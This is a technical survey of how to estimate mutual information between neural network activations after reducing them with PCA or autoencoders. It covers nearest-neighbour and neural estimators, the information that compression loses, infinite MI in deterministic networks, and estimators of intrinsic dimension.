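# Estimating mutual information after dimensionality reduction and learned compression of activations

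## Mutual information and why activations are compressed before it is measured

Mutual information (MI) is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948, and neuroscientists, geneticists and machine-learning researchers now use it to measure dependence without assuming a linear relationship.

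In neural network research, the variables are often activations, the vectors of numbers that a layer produces for each input. Researchers may want to know how much a layer's activations reveal about the input, the correct label, or another layer's activations. But a layer can easily have thousands of coordinates, and general-purpose methods for estimating MI from samples fail at much lower dimensions. Researchers therefore often compress the activations first. An encoder maps each activation vector to a short vector, called its code, and the researchers estimate the MI between codes. The encoder may be principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions of greatest variance, or the compressing half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a vector and then reconstruct it. Whether the estimate is informative about the original activations depends on what the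 encoder discarded and how accurately the estimator works on the codes.

### The quantity itself

Suppose X and Y have a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability density of each pair of values, and marginal distributions p(x) and p(y), which describe each variable alone. If X and Y were independent, the joint distribution would equal the product p(x)p(y). MI is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the joint distribution and that product:

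I(X;Y) = average of ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The average is taken over pairs that occur together. MI is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the base-2 logarithm, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. For instance, if Y is a copy of a fair coin toss X, each of the two possible pairs has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if X and Y were independent. The ratio is always 2, so the MI is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is 1 bit.

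For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ there is an exact formula:

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives 0.83 nats, or 1.20 bits. The calculation is almost as easy for Gaussian vectors. One finds the pairs of linear combinations, one from each vector, that correlate most strongly (the canonical correlations), applies the formula to each pair and adds the results. Ten separate pairs with ρ = 0.9 give a total of 8.3 nats.

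Even in this easy case, MI is hard to estimate accurately when it is large. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that a small error in ρ produces an error in I about ρ/(1 − ρ²) times as large. That factor is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and about 500 at ρ = 0.999, where the true MI is only 3.1 nats.

Compressing activations before estimating MI is plausible because I(X;Y) does not change under smooth, invertible transformations of X or Y. An encoder of this kind would therefore preserve the MI. Real encoders discard some information, and by the data-processing inequality they can lower the MI but not raise it.

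### Why raw activations are out of reach

Nobody knows the densities in the formula for real activations. They have to come from samples, and Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a short argument for how many samples that takes. Let each coordinate vary over a range A, and let the finest detail of the joint density have size a. Resolving that detail means dividing every axis into A/a intervals. With K coordinates in total, counting those of X and Y together, there are (A/a)^K cells, and the number of samples N has to be much larger than that:

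N ≫ (A/a)^K

With ten intervals per axis, estimating the joint density of two single numbers takes far more than 100 samples, and for two five-coordinate vectors it takes far more than ten billion. Two layers of 1,000 coordinates each would require more than 10^2000. Even with only two intervals per axis, the two layers would still have about 10^602 cells. This rapid growth with dimension is called the curse of dimensionality. These figures describe a bad case, in which the density may have structure anywhere in the space. Data that occupy only a small part of the space can require far fewer samples, and every compression method relies on this.

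Abdelaleem and colleagues write that, in practice, many estimators break down beyond roughly ten dimensions in total. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, tested this in a simple case. They built pairs of Gaussian vectors in which one coordinate of X correlated with one coordinate of Y, for exactly 1 bit of MI, and every other coordinate was noise. They then added noise coordinates and measured how many samples each estimator needed to come within 0.1 bit of the true value. With at most 10,000 samples, the nearest-neighbour estimator KSG failed from 13 coordinates per vector upward, and two neural estimators, MINE and InfoNCE, failed from 25 and 37 respectively. Because the dependence between X and Y stayed the same throughout, the added noise coordinates alone caused these failures.

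Holmes and Nemenman (2019) note in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* that universally good estimators provably do not exist. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a specific limit on lower bounds estimated from samples. Suppose a procedure turns N samples into a number that, for every possible distribution, is below the true MI with probability at least 99%. If N is at least 50, then whatever the data, that number will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. This limit is about 33 nats for a million samples and 46 nats for a billion.

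The reason is that samples miss rare events. An event with probability 1/N is absent from N samples at least a quarter of the time. McAllester and Stratos base a proof on this, which is easiest to follow for the divergence between a known distribution p and a distribution q that one can only sample. The proof replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence of p from this mixture is at most ln N, however large its divergence from q. Yet at least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture include none from p and look just like samples from q. A lower bound that is reliable for every distribution must be reliable for the mixture, so it has to stay below ln N for q as well. For MI, they make a similar substitution in the entropy, replacing a distribution's long tail with a shorter one that looks the same in the samples.

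An estimator can exceed the theorem's limit if it assumes something about the distribution or offers no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without guarantees. Compression can relieve the curse of dimensionality, but it does not raise this limit, because the bound does not depend on dimension. Certifying 100 nats of shared information between two eight-coordinate codes is as infeasible as certifying it between the vectors they came from.

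Foresti and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal intervals X falls into. The MI is ln n, and it takes at least n samples just to see every value of Y once.

### The nearest-neighbour estimator, step by step

The usual choice for short codes is the KSG estimator, introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004). It works from distances between samples, without constructing a density.

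Start with N pairs (x, y) and a small whole number k. For each pair, find its k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y. Call this distance r. Then look at x alone and count how many other points lie strictly closer than r. That count is n_x. Do the same in y to get n_y. The estimate is

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

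where ψ is the digamma function, a close relative of the logarithm. Its values follow from ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, and for large n it approaches ln n.

Five points and k = 1 are enough to see it run.

| Point | x | y | Nearest neighbour | r | n_x | n_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | B | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | A | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3.3 | 3.6 | D | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
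| D | 4.9 | 4.4 | C | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 6.0 | 6.5 | D | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |

For point C, the nearest neighbour is D, which differs by 1.6 in x and 0.8 in y, so r = 1.6. Only B is strictly within 1.6 of C in x, and only D is in y, so both counts are 1. A count of 0 contributes ψ(1) = −0.577 and a count of 1 contributes ψ(2) = 0.423. The sum of the two terms averages 0.246 over the five points. With ψ(5) = 1.506, the estimate is −0.577 + 1.506 − 0.246 = 0.68 nats.

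If the x values stay the same but the y values are reordered to 4.4, 1.9, 1.2, 6.5, 3.6, points that are close in x are mostly no longer close in y. The nearest joint neighbour tends to be further away, more points fall within r on each axis separately, and the estimate drops to −0.18 nats. True MI cannot be negative, so this result also gives an idea of how much estimates from five points vary.

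If the digammas are replaced with logarithms, the formula is approximately the average of ln [kN / (n_x n_y)]. The fraction is the ratio from the definition of MI, where k/N estimates the joint probability of a small neighbourhood, and n_x/N and n_y/N estimate the two marginal probabilities.

Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4, because a larger k reduces the scatter but increases the systematic error. They also advise adding noise of about 10^−10 when data contain exact ties, since ties spoil the counting. Activations often contain ties, for example after a ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero. In tests by Kraskov and colleagues, the estimate was zero on average for independent variables, within statistical error, though they had no proof of this. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) later proved that KSG converges to the true MI as the number of samples grows, in *Demystifying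 Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*. Holmes and Nemenman added error bars and a check for bias.

The derivation assumes that the density is about constant within distance r of each point. This approximation is good in two dimensions with a few thousand samples, because the nearest neighbours are close. It is poor in hundreds of dimensions, where even the nearest neighbour is far away and the neighbourhood includes regions of very different density. Gowri and colleagues tested KSG on image pairs with 784 coordinates and protein data with 1,024. They found that it ranked datasets well by their MI but consistently underestimated the MI, by different amounts for the two kinds of data.

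### Other estimators applied to codes

KSG grew out of the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator, an older method for estimating entropy (the average uncertainty in a single variable). This method estimates the density around each point from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. If k of the other n − 1 points lie within a ball, the density there is about k/(n − 1) divided by the ball's volume. Averaging the negative logarithm of the density, with a digamma correction, gives the entropy. MI is the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y minus their joint entropy. Estimating each term separately with the same k mixes different length scales, because neighbours are further apart in the joint space, and the biases do not cancel. KSG avoids this by using one distance per point for all three terms.

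Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016), in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*, reduce the bias differently, by averaging the estimates for several values of k with weights chosen so that the leading bias terms cancel. Without this weighting, the leading term typically shrinks only as n^(−2/d) with n samples in d dimensions, so at d = 20 halving it takes about a thousand times as many samples. For large samples, the weighted Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator (WKL) attains the best possible accuracy in any dimension, while the unweighted one typically does so only in up to three dimensions. WKL requires a smoothness assumption that becomes stricter as the dimension rises.

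Neural estimators drop distances altogether. They train a critic, a network T(x, y) that gives a high score to pairs that belong together and a low score to pairs that do not. In the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced, mismatched pairs come from shuffling the y values within a batch. Training then maximises

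average of T over true pairs − ln (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

With exact averages, this quantity never exceeds the MI, and it equals the MI when T is the logarithm of the density ratio plus any constant. On 20-dimensional Gaussians, MINE's estimates were clearly closer to the true MI than KSG's. But a few rare shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate the average of e^T, which makes the estimates unstable. Belghazi and colleagues also stated a theorem that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. The corrected theorem requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the largest score the critic can give.

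InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), trains a critic to pick out the true partner of x from a batch of K candidate y values. The estimate is ln K minus the average classification loss. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the estimate cannot exceed ln K, which is 4.9 nats, or 7 bits, for a batch of 128. InfoNCE also underestimates MI values well below this limit. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that when the true MI is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 with K = 64. Their bound also implies that when the true MI is 7 bits, the estimate is at most about 6 bits with K = 128. InfoNCE's advantage is that its estimates are much steadier than MINE's.

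A separate compression step can help even neural estimators, although a critic that copes with long vectors presumably already compresses them by finding the relevant features itself. Foresti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by pairing images so that the two in a pair shared only class information. On raw pixels, the neural estimators they tried failed completely. After a trained image network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE, InfoNCE and KSG all came within 0.03 nats of the true MI, which ranged from 0 to 2.3 nats. WKL's error still equalled the true MI at every level above zero, so a short code does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The test was also fairly easy, because image networks tend to keep class information.

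### Two steps, two errors

Gowri and colleagues split the N pairs at random into two halves and train the encoders on one half. They then use the encoders to turn the other half into codes, with eight coordinates per variable by default, and run KSG on those codes. They separate the halves because an encoder can overfit to accidental matches between X and Y in its training pairs, and these matches would inflate a KSG estimate made on the same pairs. The split also leaves only half of the data for the estimate. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, also compress before estimating, and apply this approach to the layers of a network. They use autoencoders as compressors and try several methods on the codes, including entropy estimators of the Kozachenko–Leonenko type.

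Write Z_X and Z_Y for the codes and Î for the number that comes out at the end. The total shortfall splits exactly into two parts:

I(X;Y) − Î = [I(X;Y) − I(Z_X;Z_Y)] + [I(Z_X;Z_Y) − Î]

The first bracket is the information loss, the MI that the encoders discard, and it is never negative. Gowri and colleagues show that when only Y is compressed, this loss equals the uncertainty about X given the code minus the uncertainty about X given all of Y. The second bracket is the estimation error, the difference between the true MI of the codes and the estimate from finite samples, and it can be positive or negative.

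Increasing the code width, the number of coordinates in the code, usually reduces the loss of shared information in compression but increases estimation error because of the curse of dimensionality. A narrow code is easy to estimate from but may have lost the information of interest. The two errors can also offset each other if the estimator overshoots on codes that have lost information, so an accurate final estimate is weak evidence that either step worked.

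Estimation error is also easier to detect than information loss, because it makes the estimate drift as the sample grows or vary between random subsets of the data. Information loss produces no such signs. Suppose two layers share 5 nats, their codes share 2, and KSG returns 2.05 with an error bar of 0.1. With the encoders fixed, more samples will only tighten the error bar around 2, and the output will look the same as if the layers themselves had shared 2 nats.

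## How much information a compression step can lose

Information loss leaves no trace in the estimate, but it has an exact formula. The formula comes from the chain rule for MI, which also proves the data-processing inequality. For activations X, another variable Y and an encoder E, the inequality is

I(E(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The code depends only on X, so any information it contains about Y was already in X. This holds for every encoder, linear or nonlinear.

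### The exact loss

The conditional MI, I(X;Y | W), is the MI that remains between X and Y for someone who already knows W, averaged over the values of W. It is never negative. The chain rule uses it to split what X and W together tell about Y:

I(X,W;Y) = I(W;Y) + I(X;Y | W)

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* call this the Kolmogorov identity and derive the data-processing inequality from it. Let W be the code E(X). Since the code is a function of X, it adds nothing to what X tells about Y, and the left side is just I(X;Y). Therefore

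I(X;Y) − I(E(X);Y) = I(X;Y | E(X))

The right side is the loss. The encoder loses information about Y when it maps different activation vectors to the same code and knowing which of them occurred would still help to predict Y.

When both variables have codes, the same step applies twice. Compressing X leaves I(Z_X;Y), and compressing Y then takes a further share of what is left:

I(X;Y) − I(Z_X;Z_Y) = I(X;Y | Z_X) + I(Z_X;Y | Z_Y)

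The last term contains Z_X instead of X because Y's encoder can add to the loss only by discarding information that X's encoder kept. Suppose X and Y both consist of the same two fair coin flips, A and B, so they share 2 bits. If X's encoder keeps A and Y's encoder keeps B, the two codes are independent and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. Comparing each code with the other uncompressed variable would not reveal this total loss, because each code still has 1 bit of MI with that variable. If both encoders keep A, the loss is 1 + 0 = 1 bit.

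Measuring the MI between the discarded part and Y can also miss information that the encoder loses. Let X again be the coin flips A and B, and let Y record whether they agree. Neither flip alone has any MI with Y, but together they determine it. An encoder that keeps A and drops B therefore loses the full bit of information about Y. The conditional MI between B and Y given A includes this loss because it measures what B adds once A is known.

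### When a code loses nothing

The loss is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given the code, meaning that the probabilities of Y given X depend on X only through the code. Statisticians call such a code a sufficient statistic of X for Y. If Y is a label with ten classes, the ten class probabilities given x are a sufficient code however many coordinates X has, and any nine of them are enough because all ten sum to one. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, put sufficiency for the label first among the properties that a classifier's internal representation should have.

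Sufficiency is relative to some Y. A code that is sufficient for the label may contain little information about the next layer, and it usually loses a lot of information about X. *Relative Information Loss in the PCA* (Geiger and Kubin, 2012) shows that for continuous data with a joint density, dropping any coordinate loses an infinite amount of information about X, so it measures the loss as a fraction. Going from 1,000 coordinates to 10 loses 99% of the information, whichever coordinates remain. This measure counts every bit of X equally, so it doesn't show whether the lost 99% was relevant to Y.

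An invertible encoder is sufficient for every Y at once. The proof applies the data-processing inequality first to encoding and then to decoding:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(E(X);Y) ≥ I(E⁻¹(E(X));Y) = I(X;Y)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal. Butakov and colleagues require an inverse only on the vectors that occur, so the code can be shorter than the vector. In a set of photographs of one fixed scene, for example, the camera's position and orientation determine every pixel, so six numbers can encode the whole image. Their proof uses densities. A smooth map stretches the data, which changes the entropy of X and the entropy of X given Y by the same amount, the average logarithm of the stretching factor. MI is the difference between these entropies, so the change cancels. The map may be smooth only in pieces, but it may flatten the data only on a set of probability zero.

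A code can keep all the information about Y without being invertible. If X has 1,000 independent coordinates and only the first affects Y, a code that keeps only that coordinate loses no information about Y, although no decoder could recover the other 999. Butakov and colleagues prove more generally that the loss is zero if the discarded part is noise that is independent of the code and Y jointly. Independence from each separately is not enough. In the example of the agreeing coins, B is independent of A and independent of Y, but not of the two together.

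Real encoders are at best approximately invertible. Butakov and colleagues also prove that an encoder can lose any amount of MI, including all of it, even if it has the smallest squared reconstruction error possible for its type and code width.

### The inequality does not limit the estimate

The data-processing inequality applies to true mutual information (MI), not to estimates. Suppose the true MI is 1 nat between the activations and 0.9 nats between their codes. An estimator applied to the codes could still return 1.1 nats, which is above the MI of the activations. An estimate from codes is therefore not automatically a lower bound on the MI of the activations. A valid lower confidence limit on the MI of the codes is also a valid lower confidence limit on the MI of the activations, provided that the researchers fixed the encoders before drawing the samples for the estimate.

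Estimators of mutual information (MI) commonly make errors in practice. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) proposes three checks on any estimator. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when one variable is processed further, and should double when a second, independent copy of the data is added. None of the estimators tested on images passed all three checks. Those built on generative models failed the independence and processing checks when MI was low, and those built on critics failed the doubling check when MI was high.

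*MIST* (2025), which presents an estimator trained with supervised learning, applies similar checks to MNIST handwritten digits compressed with PCA. One check pairs an image with a copy that shows only its top rows, then adds a second copy with three fewer rows. The second copy contains nothing new, so the true MI between the images stays the same. The MI between the codes might change, because the code of the shorter copy need not be a function of the code of the longer one. Either the PCA step or the estimator could therefore cause the check to fail.

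Compression also complicates comparisons between layers. If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, the true MI with the input cannot increase from layer to layer, but it can increase once the layers are compressed separately. Suppose one layer has the coordinates A and 0.1·B, where A and B are independent with equal variance, and the next layer rescales them to 0.1·A and B. PCA with a code width of one keeps A from the first layer and B from the second. If Y depends only on B, the code's MI with Y is zero at the first layer and reaches its full value at the second, although the uncompressed layers are equally informative about Y. This increase would appear even with a perfect estimator. *High-Dimensional Smoothed Entropy Estimation via Dimensionality Reduction* (Greenewald, Kingsbury and Yu, 2023) found no such increase in a small image classifier compressed to three or five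 principal components, but warns that it can happen when PCA captures too little of the variance.

### Infinite mutual information in deterministic networks

From here on, let X be a network's input and T the activations of one of its layers. The original MI was finite in the examples so far, but the MI between X and T is usually infinite. Most networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose T is a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Knowing X fixes every decimal place of T. Each decimal place adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and T has infinitely many of them, so the MI is infinite.

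Amjad and Geiger prove that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the input has a continuous component and the activation function is tanh, a sigmoid or a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. This is true even of narrow layers because, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, a layer with few neurons can still encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its values. The theorem does not cover an ordinary ReLU layer, which can output exact zeros. But Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, point out that with continuous inputs the MI is infinite unless the layer's output is purely discrete. A ReLU layer that passes on any continuous variation therefore also has infinite MI with the input. The MI between two layers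 of a deterministic network is infinite under the same condition, since the later layer is a function of the earlier one.

Treating the dataset as the complete list of possible inputs makes the MI finite but hardly more useful. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) examined a small tanh network with 4,096 equally likely inputs. For almost all weights, such a network gives every input a different activation vector, so the MI is ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, before, during and after training. Earlier researchers had estimated the MI by sorting each neuron's values into bins, and had interpreted changes in the estimates as phases of training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that these estimates depended on the bin size and approached a constant 8.3 nats as the bins shrank.

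MI with a class label does not have this problem because it cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 2.3 nats for ten classes.

Compression can hide an infinite MI behind an ordinary-looking number. Let the input consist of two independent Gaussian variables, X1 and X2, each with variance 1, and let the layer compute

T = X1 + 0.1·X2

T is a continuous function of the input, so I(X;T) is infinite. Now compress the input by keeping only X1. The term 0.1·X2, with variance 0.01, then acts as noise. For a Gaussian signal in independent Gaussian noise, the MI is ½ ln(1 + signal variance / noise variance), so

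I(X1;T) = ½ ln(1 + 1/0.01) = ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.31 nats

The 2.31 nats depend entirely on what the compressor discarded. If the code is any weighted sum of X1 and X2, and θ is the angle between its weight vector and T's weight vector (1, 0.1), then the correlation between the code and T is cos θ, and the Gaussian formula gives an MI of −ln |sin θ|.

| Code | Angle θ | MI with T (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| X2 only | 84.3° | 0.005 |
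| X1 only | 5.7° | 2.31 |
| Closer to T | 1° | 4.05 |
| Closer still | 0.1° | 6.35 |
| Same direction as T | 0° | infinite |

The network is the same in every row, but the choice of compressor can produce any value in this range. Training can also change the MI measured after compression while I(X;T) stays infinite. For example, reducing the weight on X2 from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the MI between X1 and T from 2.31 to 4.61 nats.

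### Noise before compression and noise after it

To obtain a finite quantity, researchers make the network itself noisy. Goldfeld and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every neuron in the hidden layers, during training as well as measurement. In the example, let ε be noise with β = 0.1. The MI between the input and the noisy activation is then

I(X;T + ε) = ½ ln(1 + 1.01/0.01) = ½ ln 102 ≈ 2.31 nats

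This is almost the same as before, because ε is as large as the discarded term 0.1·X2. But now the researcher has chosen the noise and can report its size. Compression also loses a finite amount of information. Keeping only X1 leaves ½ ln 51, or 1.97 nats, so the loss is 0.35 nats. The chain rule gives the same loss, because X2 and T + ε share ½ ln 2 nats once X1 is known.

The MI still depends on β, and at β = 0.01 it would be 4.61 nats. Two studies with different noise levels therefore measure different quantities. Goldfeld and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with different amounts of noise to test how much a network tolerates. Validation errors averaged 50 without noise, 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and about 2,200 at β = 0.5. Less noise keeps the network closer to an ordinary one but makes estimation require more samples, so they sometimes chose a larger β than was best for performance.

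Adilova and colleagues object that practitioners rarely add noise of this kind, so they study dropout, a common training method that multiplies activations by random numbers. Standard dropout multiplies each neuron's output by 0 or 1. They prove that the MI remains infinite under standard dropout unless the zeros block all information, in which case it is zero. Gaussian dropout, which multiplies by random numbers centred on 1, makes the MI finite under mild conditions on the inputs and activations. The MI is then finite for all later layers too, by the data-processing inequality, provided no connection bypasses the noisy layer. Networks with residual connections, which carry activations around a layer, may not meet this condition.

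The order of noise and compression also matters. If the noise is added first, the quantity of interest is I(T + ε;Y), which does not depend on the encoder, and the MI of the code E(T + ε) can only be equal or lower. If the noise is added last, the code is E(T) + ε, and its MI depends on the code's arbitrary scale. For example, an encoder that multiplies T by 10 is invertible, so it loses no information. With β = 0.1, adding noise before this encoder leaves the MI with the input at 2.31 nats, but adding it after gives 4.61 nats, because the encoder makes the signal ten times larger relative to the noise. An autoencoder can settle on any scale during training, so MI values obtained by adding noise to its codes are hard to compare with any others.

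For PCA without rescaling, the two procedures produce codes with the same distribution, because projecting equal, independent Gaussian noise onto perpendicular directions leaves noise of the same size in each. Even then, only adding noise to the full vector gives a finite original quantity to measure the loss against. Greenewald and colleagues chose this option, noting that without noise, removing a low-variance direction can change the entropy by an unlimited amount. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, each deleted direction contributes at least the noise entropy, and at most slightly more if the activations vary little there. Their estimator therefore adds the noise entropy back for each deleted direction.

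Butakov and colleagues turn this into a limit on the information loss. If PCA reduces n noisy coordinates to k, and λ is the largest variance that the noise-free activations have in any discarded direction, then

0 ≤ loss ≤ ((n − k)/2) · ln(1 + λ/σ²)

For 1,000 coordinates, a code width of 10 and λ equal to the noise variance, the limit is 343 nats, which is too loose to be useful for most purposes. It falls below half a nat only if λ is about a thousandth of the noise variance or smaller. Using each discarded direction's own variance in place of λ tightens the limit, often considerably if most of those variances are close to zero. The proof also requires the noise to be independent of Y, so the limit applies when Y is the input or the label, but not when Y is a later layer that received the noisy activations.

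## The assumption of low dimension: of the data and of the dependence

Replacing 1,000 coordinates with ten can preserve MI only if something about the data is low-dimensional. The usual justification is that activations occupy a small part of the space available to them. But this concerns one variable at a time, while MI depends on what two variables share. Three different numbers are easy to confuse here:

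- The linear rank is the number of linear directions in which the data vary. It equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components.
- The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe where the data lie.
- The dependence dimension is the smallest code width that can keep all the information two variables share.

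If the 1,000 independent coordinates of X in the earlier example are each Gaussian with variance 1, the linear rank and the intrinsic dimension of X are both 1,000, but the dependence dimension is 1 because only the first coordinate affects Y.

Now let t be uniform between 0 and π, let Y be a noisy copy of t, and let

X = √2 · (cos t, cos 2t, cos 3t, …, cos 1000t)

The single number t determines the whole vector, so the data lie on a curved line and the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the 1,000 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the linear rank is 1,000. The covariance matrix is the same as in the Gaussian example, so PCA cannot distinguish the two datasets. The dependence dimension is again 1, because cos t is one-to-one between 0 and π, so the first coordinate alone identifies t.

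Language models contain curves of this kind. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break the line at the right place. They averaged the activations of an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve with intrinsic dimension 1, but six principal components are needed to capture 95% of their variance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to individual activations in a language model. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, so even a well-studied curve may have a simple shape over only part of its length.

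The definitions should allow only reasonably smooth encoders, such as the functions that neural networks compute. Without this restriction, dimension would not be a useful concept. An encoder could pack two numbers into one by alternating their decimal digits, so that 0.123 and 0.987 become 0.192837. This loses no information, and repeating it would give any pair of variables a dependence dimension of 1. The restriction rules out this encoder because the packed number jumps wherever a digit rolls over.

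### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart of these. According to the manifold hypothesis, real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Butakov and colleagues define a strict and a loose version.

In the strict version, the data are exactly X = f(ξ), where ξ is a vector that has a density and no more coordinates than X. To meet the conditions given earlier for preserving MI, f must be invertible and piecewise smooth, and it must flatten the data only on a set of probability zero. This last condition means that det(JᵀJ) ≠ 0 almost everywhere, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The vector ξ is then a lossless code for X.

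In the loose version, the data are X + Z, where X satisfies the strict version and Z is small by some metric. Real activations probably satisfy the loose version at best, which guarantees much less. A small Z can still contain all the information about Y, as can the low-variance directions that PCA discards. If Z varies in every direction, the exact intrinsic dimension equals the ambient dimension, however small Z is. The data then look low-dimensional only at distances much larger than Z.

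### Linear measures

Noise makes almost every covariance matrix full rank, so researchers use softer counts of its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … . One is the explained-variance threshold, the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all λ) ≥ 0.9

or some other chosen fraction. Another is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D, and adding a very small eigenvalue barely changes it. Measures of dimension can disagree widely. If one direction has variance 100 and 999 others have variance 1, the rank is 1,000, reaching 90% of the variance takes 891 directions, and the participation ratio is about 110.

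The participation ratio also depends on the sample size. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with P inputs and Q recorded neurons, the usual estimate follows approximately

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

on average, if the activation vectors have similar lengths and all three numbers are large. With 4,096 neurons and a true value of 50, the formula gives about 45 for 483 inputs but only about 24 for 48 inputs. The bias comes from products in which the same input or neuron appears more than once, and Chun and colleagues remove most of it by averaging only over distinct ones. They tested the correction on sentences in nine languages, using the last token's activations in Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. With a tenth of the 483 sentences per language, the usual formula gave values that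 were much too low in every layer, although it preserved the overall shape of the profile across layers.

However, these measures would not account for curvature even with unlimited data. For the curved line with 1,000 cosines, the participation ratio is 1,000 and the 90% threshold gives 900.

### Measures based on neighbours

Estimators of intrinsic dimension use distances between nearby points, because a curved manifold is almost flat at small scales. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), which needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

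Suppose the density is about constant within distance r₂ of a point. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball with half the radius has 2^(−d) times the volume, so this is the probability that r₁ is less than half of r₂. For the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ and any m ≥ 1,

probability that μ exceeds m = m^(−d)

The density itself has cancelled out. If F(μ) is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ, rearranging gives

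d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ

Facco and colleagues plot the numerator against the denominator for all points and take the slope of a straight line through the origin. They leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, which can distort the fit. Maximum likelihood gives a shorter formula for N points:

d = N / (sum of ln μ over all points)

For five points with ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0, the logarithms sum to 1.70, so the estimate is 5/1.70, or about 2.9.

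The older Levina–Bickel estimator uses k neighbours. With T_i(x) for the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x is

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(T_k(x) / T_i(x)) ]^(−1), with i running from 1 to k − 1

Averaging 1/d(x) over all points and inverting the average gives a single dimension estimate for the dataset. For k = 2, this is the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN. A larger k reduces the scatter but requires the density to be constant over a larger neighbourhood. A newer variant, GRIDE, compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the (k/2)-th.

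All of these estimates depend on scale. Facco and colleagues generated 50,000 points on a plane and added very slight noise in 20 other directions. When they kept about 1,000 points, the distance between neighbours was much larger than the noise, and TwoNN gave the expected value of 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, noise made up more of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend computing the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau. For MNIST images of the digit 2, they found a plateau at 13.4, using between 300 and 500 images. All 1,032 images gave a higher value, which they attribute to noise.

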